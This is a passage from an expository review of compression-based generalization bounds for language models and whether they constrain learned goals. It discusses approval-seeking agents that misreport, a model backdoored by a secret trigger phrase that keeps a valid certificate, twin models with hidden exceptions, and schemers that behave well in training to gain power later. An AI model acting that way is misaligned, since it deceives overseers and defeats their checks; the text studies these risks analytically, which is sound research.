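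The bound requires only that the code exists and that we know its length. Actually sending a model this way would be impractical, because the number of candidates the sender must search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove a limit on how much the actual code length can differ from this sum, and they estimate the difference at below 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

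They put these lengths into Finzi and colleagues' theorem for models with up to a billion parameters. With compute-optimal training, the bounds were lower than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding did not make the model worse. The description length was roughly one bit per parameter, and this figure fell as a power law as the models grew. Since $\mathcal{C}$ is proportional to it, the certified gap shrinks with scale. On OpenWebText split into single characters, where uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats, the gap was 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. If the power law continues, the gap will shrink toward zero, but the fit uses only the five largest models on each dataset.

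Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions. This may not mean that large models learn simpler functions, because coding with a larger student also uses more computation. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small models have shorter descriptions than the ones they found.

The method also detects memorization. Training a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the description grew so quickly that the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

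### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

All the bounds discussed so far limit errors in predicting text. Zhu and colleagues bound the average reward that a model earns on tasks, which is closer to what people mean by an objective. They train models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. They applied this method to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into the database language SQL, starting each time from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

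They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using ordinary LoRA. They then had a student attempt the same tasks and trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training could change only 3,984 numbers in the student, 16 at each of 249 places in the network, and fixed matrices turned these numbers into changes to the full weight matrices. After training, they rounded each number to one of five values. The description lists which value each number has, and another 84 bits record the five values and the choice among ten rounding schemes. In programming and general knowledge, the list compressed especially well because more than 80% of the numbers rounded to the same value near zero.

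A model may answer the same question differently each time, and the ordinary bound doesn't account for this second source of randomness. Zhu and colleagues handle it by reformulating how the model picks a token, so that it adds independent random noise to every token's score and takes the highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the model's original probabilities. Because the noise doesn't depend on the model, they can treat it as part of the data. They estimated accuracy from 64 attempts at each of 4,096 prompts.

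The last column of this table shows what their formula gives for each domain at 95% confidence:

| Domain | Training prompts | Description, bits | Penalty, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text to SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with their report that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. The bounds are 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the students must have learned something that carries over to new prompts. Some of it may be formatting, since a SQL query or a general-knowledge answer without the required markers counts as wrong.

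A description of 3,426 bits would fit in a short paragraph of text, but it describes only the change to Qwen3.5-4B. The base model counts as part of the code and adds nothing to the length. The short description therefore shows that a small change was enough, but it doesn't show that the trained model is simple, because whatever tendencies the base model already had carry over without making the description longer.

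This accounting is valid only if the base model doesn't depend on the training prompts. The datasets are public and older than Qwen3.5, so the base model may have seen some of the problems in pretraining. If it did, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

#### The theorem for a different source

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for prompts from a source $\mathcal{Q}$ that differs from the training source. It requires $m'$ prompts from the new source and a way of checking the answers to them. If the student was chosen without using these prompts and makes $n'$ attempts at each, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average reward satisfies

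$$R_{\mathcal{Q}} \ge \hat R_{\mathcal{Q}} - \Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}},$$

where $\hat R_{\mathcal{Q}}$ is the average reward measured on the new prompts and $\Delta$ is the width of the reward range.

The bound no longer depends on description length, because the student is fixed before the new prompts are drawn and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. This is in effect an ordinary test on held-out data, with a margin for sampling error. For 4,096 prompts and 64 attempts, the margin is about 2.4 points whether the model's description has a thousand bits or a trillion. The bound requires labelled data from the new source, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation.

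They tested each of the four students on the other three domains. All twelve bounds were non-vacuous, and nine showed improvement over the base model. The student trained on mathematics improved in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge. The SQL student did worst, losing 4.0 points in mathematics, and no student from another domain had a bound above 13% on SQL. All four students had short descriptions and good bounds in their own domains, so neither property could have been used to predict which skills would transfer.

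#### Judges of other models

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often a language model "judge" disagrees with the correct label. A judge reads another model's answer to a prompt and classifies it as safe or unsafe. A second version bounds the Brier score, which also penalizes misplaced confidence.

They too describe only the change to an existing model, and they noticed that most of the description was overhead. In one configuration for Llama-Guard-3-8B, the learned numbers took 64 bits, while the scaling factors for its 32 layers took 512. Sharing one factor across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled examples, the penalty in the basic compression bound would be about 14 percentage points at 576 bits and about 5 at 80. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the size of the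 change affected the bound more than the size of the underlying model did.

The guarantee holds for a particular generator, so the certificate has to be computed again if the monitored model's weights, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts changes. Lamb and colleagues also state that the underlying judge must be independent of the certification data, the condition that is in doubt for Qwen3.5-4B.

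### The certified model and the original

As with the image classifiers, most of these guarantees apply to a compressed model, not the original. How much this matters depends on how well the compressed model performs. Zhu and colleagues' student models kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, whereas the first document-level bounds were for a model that could barely write. The 2-bit LLaMA2 models come closest to being an exception, since people can download and run them as they are, but the bound on their loss still requires mixing some uniform guessing into their predictions.

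Compression doesn't remove a model's abilities evenly. In their token-level work, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the formula-generated ones. A compressed model may therefore keep the original's general rules but lose particular things the original had memorized, so good results for the compressed model don't rule out an odd learned response in the original.

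One way to bound the original model's error is to measure how often it disagrees with the compressed model. If the compressed model errs on at most 5% of inputs and the original gives a different answer on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 8%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this reasoning in *Bound to Disagree* to derive a guarantee for the unmodified original. The comparison doesn't require labeled data, because it depends only on whether the two models' answers match.

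The bound is looser for the original model than for its compressed stand-in. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, the error bound was 20.2% for the stand-in and 35.1% for the original. The paper also certifies two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On a loss that can't exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, a small language model, and 0.152 for GPT-2, although both had test losses of around 0.01.

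Bazinet and colleagues can also put an upper limit on the difference in error between an original model and its quantized version when both are too large for a useful bound on their individual errors. For 4-bit versions of the same two models, that limit was about 2 percentage points. The comparison data must come from the same source as future inputs, because two models that almost always agree on Amazon reviews might often disagree on something else.

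Even the stored weights don't fully determine which model has the guarantee. Two deployments with identical weights can give different answers if one rounds its intermediate calculations more coarsely, and two different sets of weights can give the same answers. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) therefore attaches the guarantee to behaviour. It adds up the prior probability of all implementations that have the same loss on every input in a declared set. This saves the bits needed to single out one implementation, just as a PAC-Bayes distribution spread over equally good models saves the bits needed to single out one model.

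"Behaviour" here means only the loss. Two implementations can count as behaving the same even if they give different wrong answers to the same question or would act differently on inputs outside the declared set.

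## The case that the bounds are silent about goals

Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates don't establish what a model does outside a declared set of inputs. Similarly, no compression bound establishes what a model does on inputs that the training source never produces. This is the first reason to think the bounds don't constrain goals. The second is that even complete knowledge of a model's behaviour wouldn't be enough to determine its goal.

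### A twin with the same guarantee

Let $h$ be any model with a compression bound, and let $E$ be a set of inputs that the training source never produces. We can define a twin, $h'$, that behaves exactly like $h$ outside $E$ and differently on $E$. In CoinRun, $E$ could be all the levels where the coin isn't at the right-hand end. If $h$ fetches the coin wherever it is, $h'$ could fetch it when it's at the right-hand end and otherwise run past it to the far wall.

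The two models have the same training error and the same true error, because no training example lies in $E$ and neither does any new example from the same source. They would also score the same on any held-out test drawn from that source, so the problem isn't limited to compression bounds. In Zhao's equation, only the term $\Delta_{P\to Q}$ differs between them. If all the levels encountered in use come from $E$, the original may succeed on every level while the twin fails on all of them.

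Only one quantity in the bound changes, which is the description length. The twin's description has to state the exception:

$$L(h') \approx L(h) + L(\text{exception}).$$

(If inputs in $E$ are merely rare, the two true errors can differ, but by no more than the probability of $E$.)

### What the exception costs

The results of Zhu and colleagues for mathematics make it possible to put a price on the exception. The calculation below isn't in their paper, but it uses their formula and their figures. For a description of $C$ bits, $m$ training prompts and $n$ attempts per prompt, the main penalty on accuracy is

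$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Their mathematics student has $C = 7{,}726$, $m = 456{,}285$, $n = 64$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The three terms in the numerator are then about 5,355.3, 17.9 and 3.7, which add up to about 5,377. Dividing by 912,570 and taking the square root gives 0.0768, and multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.0864, or 8.64 percentage points. (The full penalty of 10.9 points includes another 2.2 for estimating accuracy from a subsample of 4,096 prompts, which the exception doesn't affect.)

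Now add an exception of 100 bits. The numerator rises to about 5,446 and the penalty to 8.69 points. The twin's guarantee is weaker than the original's by about a twentieth of a percentage point. Longer exceptions cost more, but not much more:

| Extra bits | Total description, bits | Main penalty, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,726 | 8.64 |
| 100 | 7,826 | 8.69 |
| 1,000 | 8,726 | 9.18 |
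| 10,000 | 17,726 | 13.07 |

A good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so 100 bits, which would hold only about a dozen characters of uncompressed text, could encode a sentence such as "If the problem is in Icelandic, add one to the answer." If the source contains no problems in Icelandic, a student with that exception scores the same as one without it. A penalty of one percentage point would allow about 1,900 bits, enough for most of a page of compressed English.

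Zhu and colleagues' code, however, describes only the 3,984 numbers that training could change and how they were rounded, so it cannot encode an exception written in words. Someone would have to extend the code before seeing the data, for instance by adding one bit that marks whether an exception follows and a fixed rule for turning the exception into behaviour. The extra bit would lengthen every description, including the original's, negligibly. How much behaviour 100 bits can specify depends on the rule.

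The narrower code doesn't rule out twins either. Another setting of the same 3,984 numbers might solve mathematics problems equally well but behave differently on everything else, and its description could be as short as the original's or shorter.

### Twins of equal length

A small example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows how two rules can fit the same data with no difference in length. The task is to learn a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Most people would guess

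$$f_1(x) = x.$$

But the data fit the following function just as well, because the added product is zero at all three points:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

At 0, $f_1$ gives 0 and $f_2$ gives 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, and for each of the 19 possible values at 0, exactly $19^{15}$ of them give that value.

Whether $f_1$ or $f_2$ has the shorter description depends on the class of functions used to build the code. As one of 361 straight lines, $f_1$ takes about 8.5 bits, while $f_2$ takes about 17 bits as a member of the class of cubic polynomials, which has 130,321 members. But $f_2$ is also one of the 361 cubics that begin with $x^3 - 4x^2$. Under a code built on that class, $f_2$ takes about 8.5 bits and $f_1$ needs a longer description.

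Ebtekar and his co-authors built the second class from the data, so a bound based on it would be invalid. But if someone had happened to fix the same code before seeing the data, the bound would have been just as valid as one based on the straight-line code. Ebtekar and his co-authors conclude that learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but doesn't indicate which one. They add that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity under some code, since we can always give the shortest descriptions to the models with the most prior weight.

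More data separates $f_1$ from $f_2$ only if the source produces numbers on which they differ. If it produced all 19 numbers, a few more examples would be enough. If it only ever produces 4, 8 and 11, the two functions remain tied even after a billion examples. Consistent objectives in the coin game are tied in this second way, so a larger sample doesn't help.

### A guarantee for every model at once

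The bound holds for every model at once, so it is true of both the original and the twin. The original has a slightly stronger guarantee, but that doesn't mean it makes fewer errors, because the bound is only an upper limit on error. In the mathematics example, the twin's guarantee is weaker by a twentieth of a point, but its accuracy on the source is exactly the same. Ranking models by their bounds shows how much we can prove about each of them, but not which one a training procedure is likely to return.

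The bounds apply to a model found by any method, including sabotage. Suppose an engineer trains a model to give wrong answers whenever a secret phrase appears, and the phrase never occurs in the source. This model's certificate is as valid as that of a model trained without sabotage.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to widen the guarantee so that it covers objectives as well as examples. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, samples requirements, each consisting of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold that the model has to meet. They ask whether a model chosen to satisfy the sampled requirements will also satisfy unseen ones from the same generator. This extends the guarantee usefully, since one fixed loss can never represent everything developers want. But a model could still satisfy every requirement the generator can produce and violate one that it can't. Shalev-Shwartz and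 Shashua accept this limitation. Their guarantee concerns the population of requirements that the generator represents, and they treat the generator's coverage and any blind spots the requirements share as separate problems.

### Honest answers and approved answers

The exceptions about Icelandic are contrived, and one could hope that training never produces anything like them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an uncontrived pair of consistent objectives.

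They imagine an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers want it to report its best estimate of the weather. They have measurements to check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. An AI that honestly reports its estimates would earn full marks in training. So would one that predicts which answer the developers would mark as correct and gives that answer. As long as the developers' marking is accurate, the two give the same answers.

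Suppose the developers' wind gauge jams after training and always reads zero. An honest system that can tell from other evidence that a gale is blowing would report the gale. A system that aims for approval would report calm weather, because the developers would mark that answer as correct.

Friedl and his co-authors prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem covers "robustly capable" agents, which act optimally for their training objective under any change in the environment. The failure is therefore goal misgeneralization, not a loss of skill.

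Adding a compression bound to such a training strategy wouldn't change the result. The bound would limit how often the developers mark answers as wrong, and the two agents are equal on that measure. Their description lengths may differ, but no one has measured them, and it isn't obvious which would be shorter. A system that aims for approval needs a model of the people who do the marking, while an honest one needs a way to turn everything it has inferred about the weather into answers, including answers about things nobody checks. The theorem rules out certainty that training will avoid the wrong agent, but it doesn't estimate how likely that agent is.

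### From behaviour to a goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even knowing exactly what an agent does in every possible situation doesn't determine its goal. They were concerned with machines inferring people's preferences from behavior, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

They describe an agent with two parts. The *reward function* $R$ gives every action in every state a score between $-1$ and $1$. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule that fixes the agent's action in each state. All the agent's skill, haste and bias belong to the planner. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed behaviour if

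$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour $\pi$ if we pair it with a planner that outputs $\pi$ for every reward function. A man who eats chocolate every evening may like chocolate and know how to get it, or he may detest chocolate and be hopeless at avoiding it. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows $\pi$ completely.

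The consequences could be severe for a machine that has to act on the preferences it infers. The *regret* of a policy is how far its reward falls short of the best attainable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

#### Adding a preference for simplicity

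Results of this kind usually depend on treating all possibilities alike, and a preference for simple ones usually removes them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add such a preference, and measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It doesn't rescue the inference, because some absurd pairs are also very simple. They give three:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
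|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, otherwise 0 |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, otherwise 0 |

On the first account, a coin-collecting agent wants nothing and moves by rote. On the second, it wants only to make exactly the moves it makes. On the third, it hates making those moves and always does what it hates most. None of these is what people mean by the agent's goal.

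The proof that these pairs are simple is short. Let $(p, R)$ be the simplest pair of all those that fit. A short program can compute $\pi$ from it, just by applying $p$ to $R$. Another short program can build any of the three absurd pairs from $\pi$. If the two programs together take at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and the same holds for the other two. No pair that fits, including the true one, can be shorter than these by more than $c$ bits.

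A similar trick reverses any goal. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ does with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An agent that seeks coins skilfully behaves identically to one that wants to avoid coins but always chooses the actions that serve its goal worst. Their descriptions differ only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planning.

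These results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language designed to give the true pair a one-character name, the true pair would easily be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the constructions above add only a few bits of complexity in it, but they don't specify how many bits are acceptable.

#### How far the proof goes

The proof shows that the absurd pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest pair, but it doesn't establish how complex the true pair is. The true pair might be the simplest, in which case choosing the shortest description would identify it. Small differences in length can matter too, since each extra bit halves a pair's weight under a simplicity prior. If double negation added ten bits, the prior would give the ordinary coin-seeker about a thousand times the weight of the backward coin-avoider.

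Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the shortest, and support this with informal arguments. A realistic account of a person has to specify many biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even one person's view can change from one occasion to another. Centuries of work on human rationality also haven't produced a simple recipe for separating what people want from their mistakes.

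These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but not that anything much shorter produces the same behaviour, which the conjecture requires. A person's actual desires and ways of thinking cause their behaviour, so describing them may also be the most compact way to describe the behaviour. We could similarly describe the history of the universe as empty initial conditions plus a "law" that lists every event. This description would be only slightly longer than the shortest possible one, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

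Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result, with an extra assumption for two of the pairs, to measures that also count computing time. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three absurd pairs, but one could get around it by dividing the states into two groups and using $(p_\pi, 0)$ in one group and $(p_g, R_\pi)$ in the other.

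Looking inside the agent might help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from how confidently Bob is playing and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who read them could tell which Alice wants the money, provided that variables with names such as "board" represent what their names suggest.

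Developers have the complete program of a model they have trained, but a compression bound uses only the program's length. The calculation therefore leaves out anything else in the program that could reveal the model's goal.

### What behaviour leaves open about rewards

Much of this ambiguity comes from not knowing the agent's planner, but a good deal would remain even if we assumed that the agent is competent. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function from competent behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of this set as a key difficulty. To choose from the set, the paper suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy does much better than other policies. This preference is reasonable, but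 it is an assumption added to the data.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly how much about an agent's reward function remains undetermined when we know how the agent plans and have unlimited data. If the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to a known formula, we can determine its reward function from its recorded trajectories only up to three kinds of change.

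One is *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step. The agent in effect pays a deposit on leaving a state and receives one on arriving at the next. Along any route the deposits cancel, except for the one at the start, so no choice of action changes. This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless.

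Behaviour in training also doesn't constrain the rewards for events that cannot occur in the training environment. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end can't touch a coin in the middle of a level during training, so its behaviour there is compatible with any reward for doing so, whether large, zero or negative. This is the twin construction again, with the exception written into the reward function.

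The remaining, less obvious change concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and each state has a reward of 1. The average reward is 1. It would also be 1 if A had a reward of 101 and B had a reward of $-99$, and the agent would behave the same way. Now suppose the environment changes slightly, so that the action leads to A 60% of the time. The average is still 1 under the original rewards, but it is 21 under the alternative, or $-19$ if we swap the two numbers. With larger numbers, we can get any average we like.

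Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever an environment's dynamics change, one can choose any expected rewards and find a reward function that produces them while still fitting the old behaviour perfectly. They point out that the result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. For simpler reward functions, this third kind of freedom disappears. They also conclude that when an environment's reachable states differ greatly from those in training, a learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a matching characterization for three standard models of how an agent plans.

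A generalization bound limits the error that comes from having only a finite sample of a source. All these theorems already assume unlimited data, so a bound can't improve on them. The ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe remains even when we know everything about the source.

### Goals defined by behaviour

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to not split the agent into a planner and a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require this split. Neither does *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which describes the failure as a policy that behaves *as if* it were pursuing the proxy. By this standard, the skilful coin-seeker and the backward coin-avoider are the same agent, because they do the same thing on every level. Predicting whether the agent will fetch the coin doesn't require choosing between the two descriptions.

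This is a good answer for AI systems. Armstrong and Mindermann needed the split because a machine that serves people's preferences better than people do themselves has to separate what people want from their mistakes. But developers of a trained model mainly want to predict what it will do. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that ambiguity about a reward doesn't matter if every reward that fits leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

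Behaviour in new environments can also remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when an agent's choices include a known kind of randomness, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. The agent's behaviour on a level with the coin in the middle is evidence of this kind.

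But defining goals by behaviour after a shift doesn't answer the twin argument, because the original and the twin differ in exactly that behaviour, and a compression bound computed from the training source doesn't constrain it. To constrain it, someone has to observe the agent in the new environment or assume a connection between the training source and the new one.

To predict behaviour under new shifts from a few observed ones, we need a hypothesis about what the agent is after, which brings back some of the difficulty with planners. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues depends on how plausible each reward function was beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann would count these prior plausibilities among what they call normative assumptions, which people can't derive from the observations and have to supply themselves.

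### Whether training would find the twin

The twin argument shows that a model with the wrong objective could have the same certificate as one that learned exactly what its developers intended. It isn't evidence that any actual model has the wrong objective.

We can construct twins for anything we have learned from experience. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a theory in which the sun stops rising tomorrow fits all past observations, but nobody takes this as a reason to expect darkness. If the twin argument were enough to justify distrusting a trained model, it would also justify distrusting every prediction.

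To show that a different goal is likely and not just possible, a critic has to say something about what training favours. There is some reason for optimism about a twin with an added exception, because the model would need a mechanism that recognizes inputs it has never seen and switches to different behaviour, and no training example rewards building one. Friedl and colleagues' example is more troubling because aiming for approval requires no such switch. Neither does going right in CoinRun. An agent that simply goes right follows a different rule from a coin-seeker, and that rule may well have the shorter description, since it doesn't require recognizing a coin. The 100 bits in the mathematics example therefore apply only to one kind of twin. A natural proxy may have a shorter description than the intended objective, and the second position addresses whether that makes the proxy a more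 likely result of training.

Theorems about goals can be proved from other premises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two training objectives, one that maximizes average reward over levels and one that minimizes the largest expected shortfall from the best attainable reward. It proves that approximately optimizing the average can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy, whereas approximately optimizing the worst case can't. When levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are rare, ignoring the coin on them barely lowers the average but causes a large shortfall on those levels. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods based on the worst case were more robust, though they didn't always find the policies that the theorem describes. The guarantee depends on the training objective and the levels it covers, not on the length of the agent's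 description.

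## The case that simplicity decides which objective is learned

The second position takes its view of what training favours from the bounds, whose codes halve a model's weight with each extra bit of description. Suppose that training follows the same weights, so that it returns each model that fits the data with a probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. For an intended objective and a proxy that are consistent in training, the odds are then

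$$\frac{\Pr(\text{proxy})}{\Pr(\text{intended})} = 2^{\,L(\text{intended}) - L(\text{proxy})}.$$

If a right-going agent takes ten bits fewer to describe than a coin-seeking one, training will produce about a thousand right-goers for every coin-seeker.

Whether gradient descent behaves even roughly like this is a separate empirical question. But people who accept that it roughly does still disagree about which objective is simpler, and an example in Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) shows why that is hard to guess. A classifier learns to separate two groups of pictures that differ in both shape and colour, and then receives the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training pictures equally well, but the networks always sort by colour. Even someone who knew that networks learn the simpler rule couldn't have predicted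 this without knowing which rule is simpler for a network.

### When the intended model is the simplest

The hopeful version of this argument is that the intended model is usually the simplest one that fits the training data. Ge and colleagues came to this view by training an image generator on 200,000 small pictures of circles. Each circle was large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background. The training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations (a baseline and three that each differed from it in one attribute), yet the generator also drew the other four correctly.

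To find out why, they replaced the pictures with points. Each combination became a corner of a cube, and a small network had to learn the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. After training on 400 points scattered around four of the corners, the network also returned points near the other four correctly.

They also built networks that fit the training corners but fail elsewhere. They trained each one on 400 ordinary points and on 400 points near the unseen corners, altering the answers for the second group. The altered answers were near random locations in 80 runs, near wrong corners in 20, and blends of the right answer and its mirror image in a further series. They measured complexity as the sum of the squares of all the network's weights and biases. This sum was consistently larger for the networks trained on altered answers than for the one that generalized.

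This measure is closely related to the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width $\sigma$, with the prior centred on zero and the posterior on the learned parameters $\beta$, the KL divergence between them is $\|\beta\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so the penalty grows with the same sum of squares.

#### The two theorems

Ge and colleagues then prove what follows if the pattern holds in general. Let $\mathcal{B}_S$ be the set of all parameter settings with the lowest possible expected loss on the training source, and let $R(\beta)$ be the complexity of a setting. They assume that the intended model $\beta^\star$ is the simplest member of this set:

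$$\beta^\star = \arg\min_{\beta\in\mathcal{B}_S} R(\beta).$$

The learner minimizes the training loss plus a penalty $\lambda R(\beta)$. The theorems cover only covariate shift.

In the first theorem, every rival in $\mathcal{B}_S$ is more complex than $\beta^\star$ by at least a fixed gap $g$. Given enough data, the learner's extra loss on the new source, compared with that of $\beta^\star$, is then with high probability at most

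$$c\,\frac{\log n}{n}\left(A + \frac{B}{g^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a constant. $A$ equals the number of parameters if the two sources are the same, and it is larger if the new source tests things that the training source hardly determines. $B$ depends on how hard the penalty pulls the parameters away from $\beta^\star$. Ten times as much data cuts the extra loss to roughly a tenth.

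The penalty eliminates the rivals because it outweighs any advantage they gain by chance on the training data. With $n$ examples, each model's training loss lies within some margin $\varepsilon$ of its expected loss, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the data grow. A rival's training loss can therefore be lower than that of $\beta^\star$ by up to $2\varepsilon$. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda = 8\varepsilon/g$, which makes the rival's penalty higher by at least $\lambda g = 8\varepsilon$, so its penalized loss is higher overall.

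The second theorem allows rivals that are almost as simple as the intended model, provided their parameters are also close to it. If a rival's complexity exceeds that of $\beta^\star$ by a small amount $r$, its parameters must lie within a distance $r^\tau$ of $\beta^\star$, with $\tau$ at least 9. The extra loss then falls as $n^{-(1-2/(3\tau))}$, up to a logarithmic factor. At $\tau = 9$ this is about $n^{-0.93}$, so ten times the data cuts the loss by a factor of 8.4 instead of 10. The rate is only slightly slower, but the condition is demanding. A rival with an excess complexity of 0.5 would have to lie within 0.002 of the intended parameters, so the condition excludes cases where two quite different objectives are almost equally simple.

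#### What the theorems assume

The elimination step does not require $\beta^\star$ to be the model that people wanted. If the simplest model in $\mathcal{B}_S$ were a proxy, the same calculation would eliminate the intended model, and more data would make that outcome more certain. The theorems therefore derive a rate of learning from an assumption about which model is simplest, and evidence for that assumption has to come from the experiment.

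The experiment gives the assumption only modest support. The failing networks had to fit twice as many points, spread over twice as many corners, and that alone could have made their weights larger. One run in the series of blends is a fair control, because its 400 extra answers are unaltered, but the paper's text compares the failing networks with the one that saw only the training corners. The choice of rivals matters more, because the identity function is about as simple as a rule for three numbers can be, while most of the rivals sent each unseen corner to an arbitrary place. Testing the assumption on goals would require a rival like "go right", which is also simple.

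The theorems require $R$ to be convex. A sum of squares is convex, but a description length in whole bits jumps between values, so it can't be convex unless it is the same for every model. The theorems therefore apply to the kind of simplicity in some PAC-Bayes bounds but not to the length of a compressed file. They also apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks.

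### Counting the ways to fail

Much of the dispute about simplicity concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training because they plan to gain power later in the service of some other goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a *counting argument* for expecting them. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, since behaving well in training serves all of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models with high reward, and other things equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of being a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

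Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorized its training data can do anything on other inputs. So there are "more" memorizers, and by that reasoning training should produce one.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. By a rough calculation, only one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of the other problems right. Yet trained networks generalize, and wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalize better.

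Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids those functions. Belrose and Pope describe experiments that added a loss term that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks also had parameters close to those that ordinary training found.

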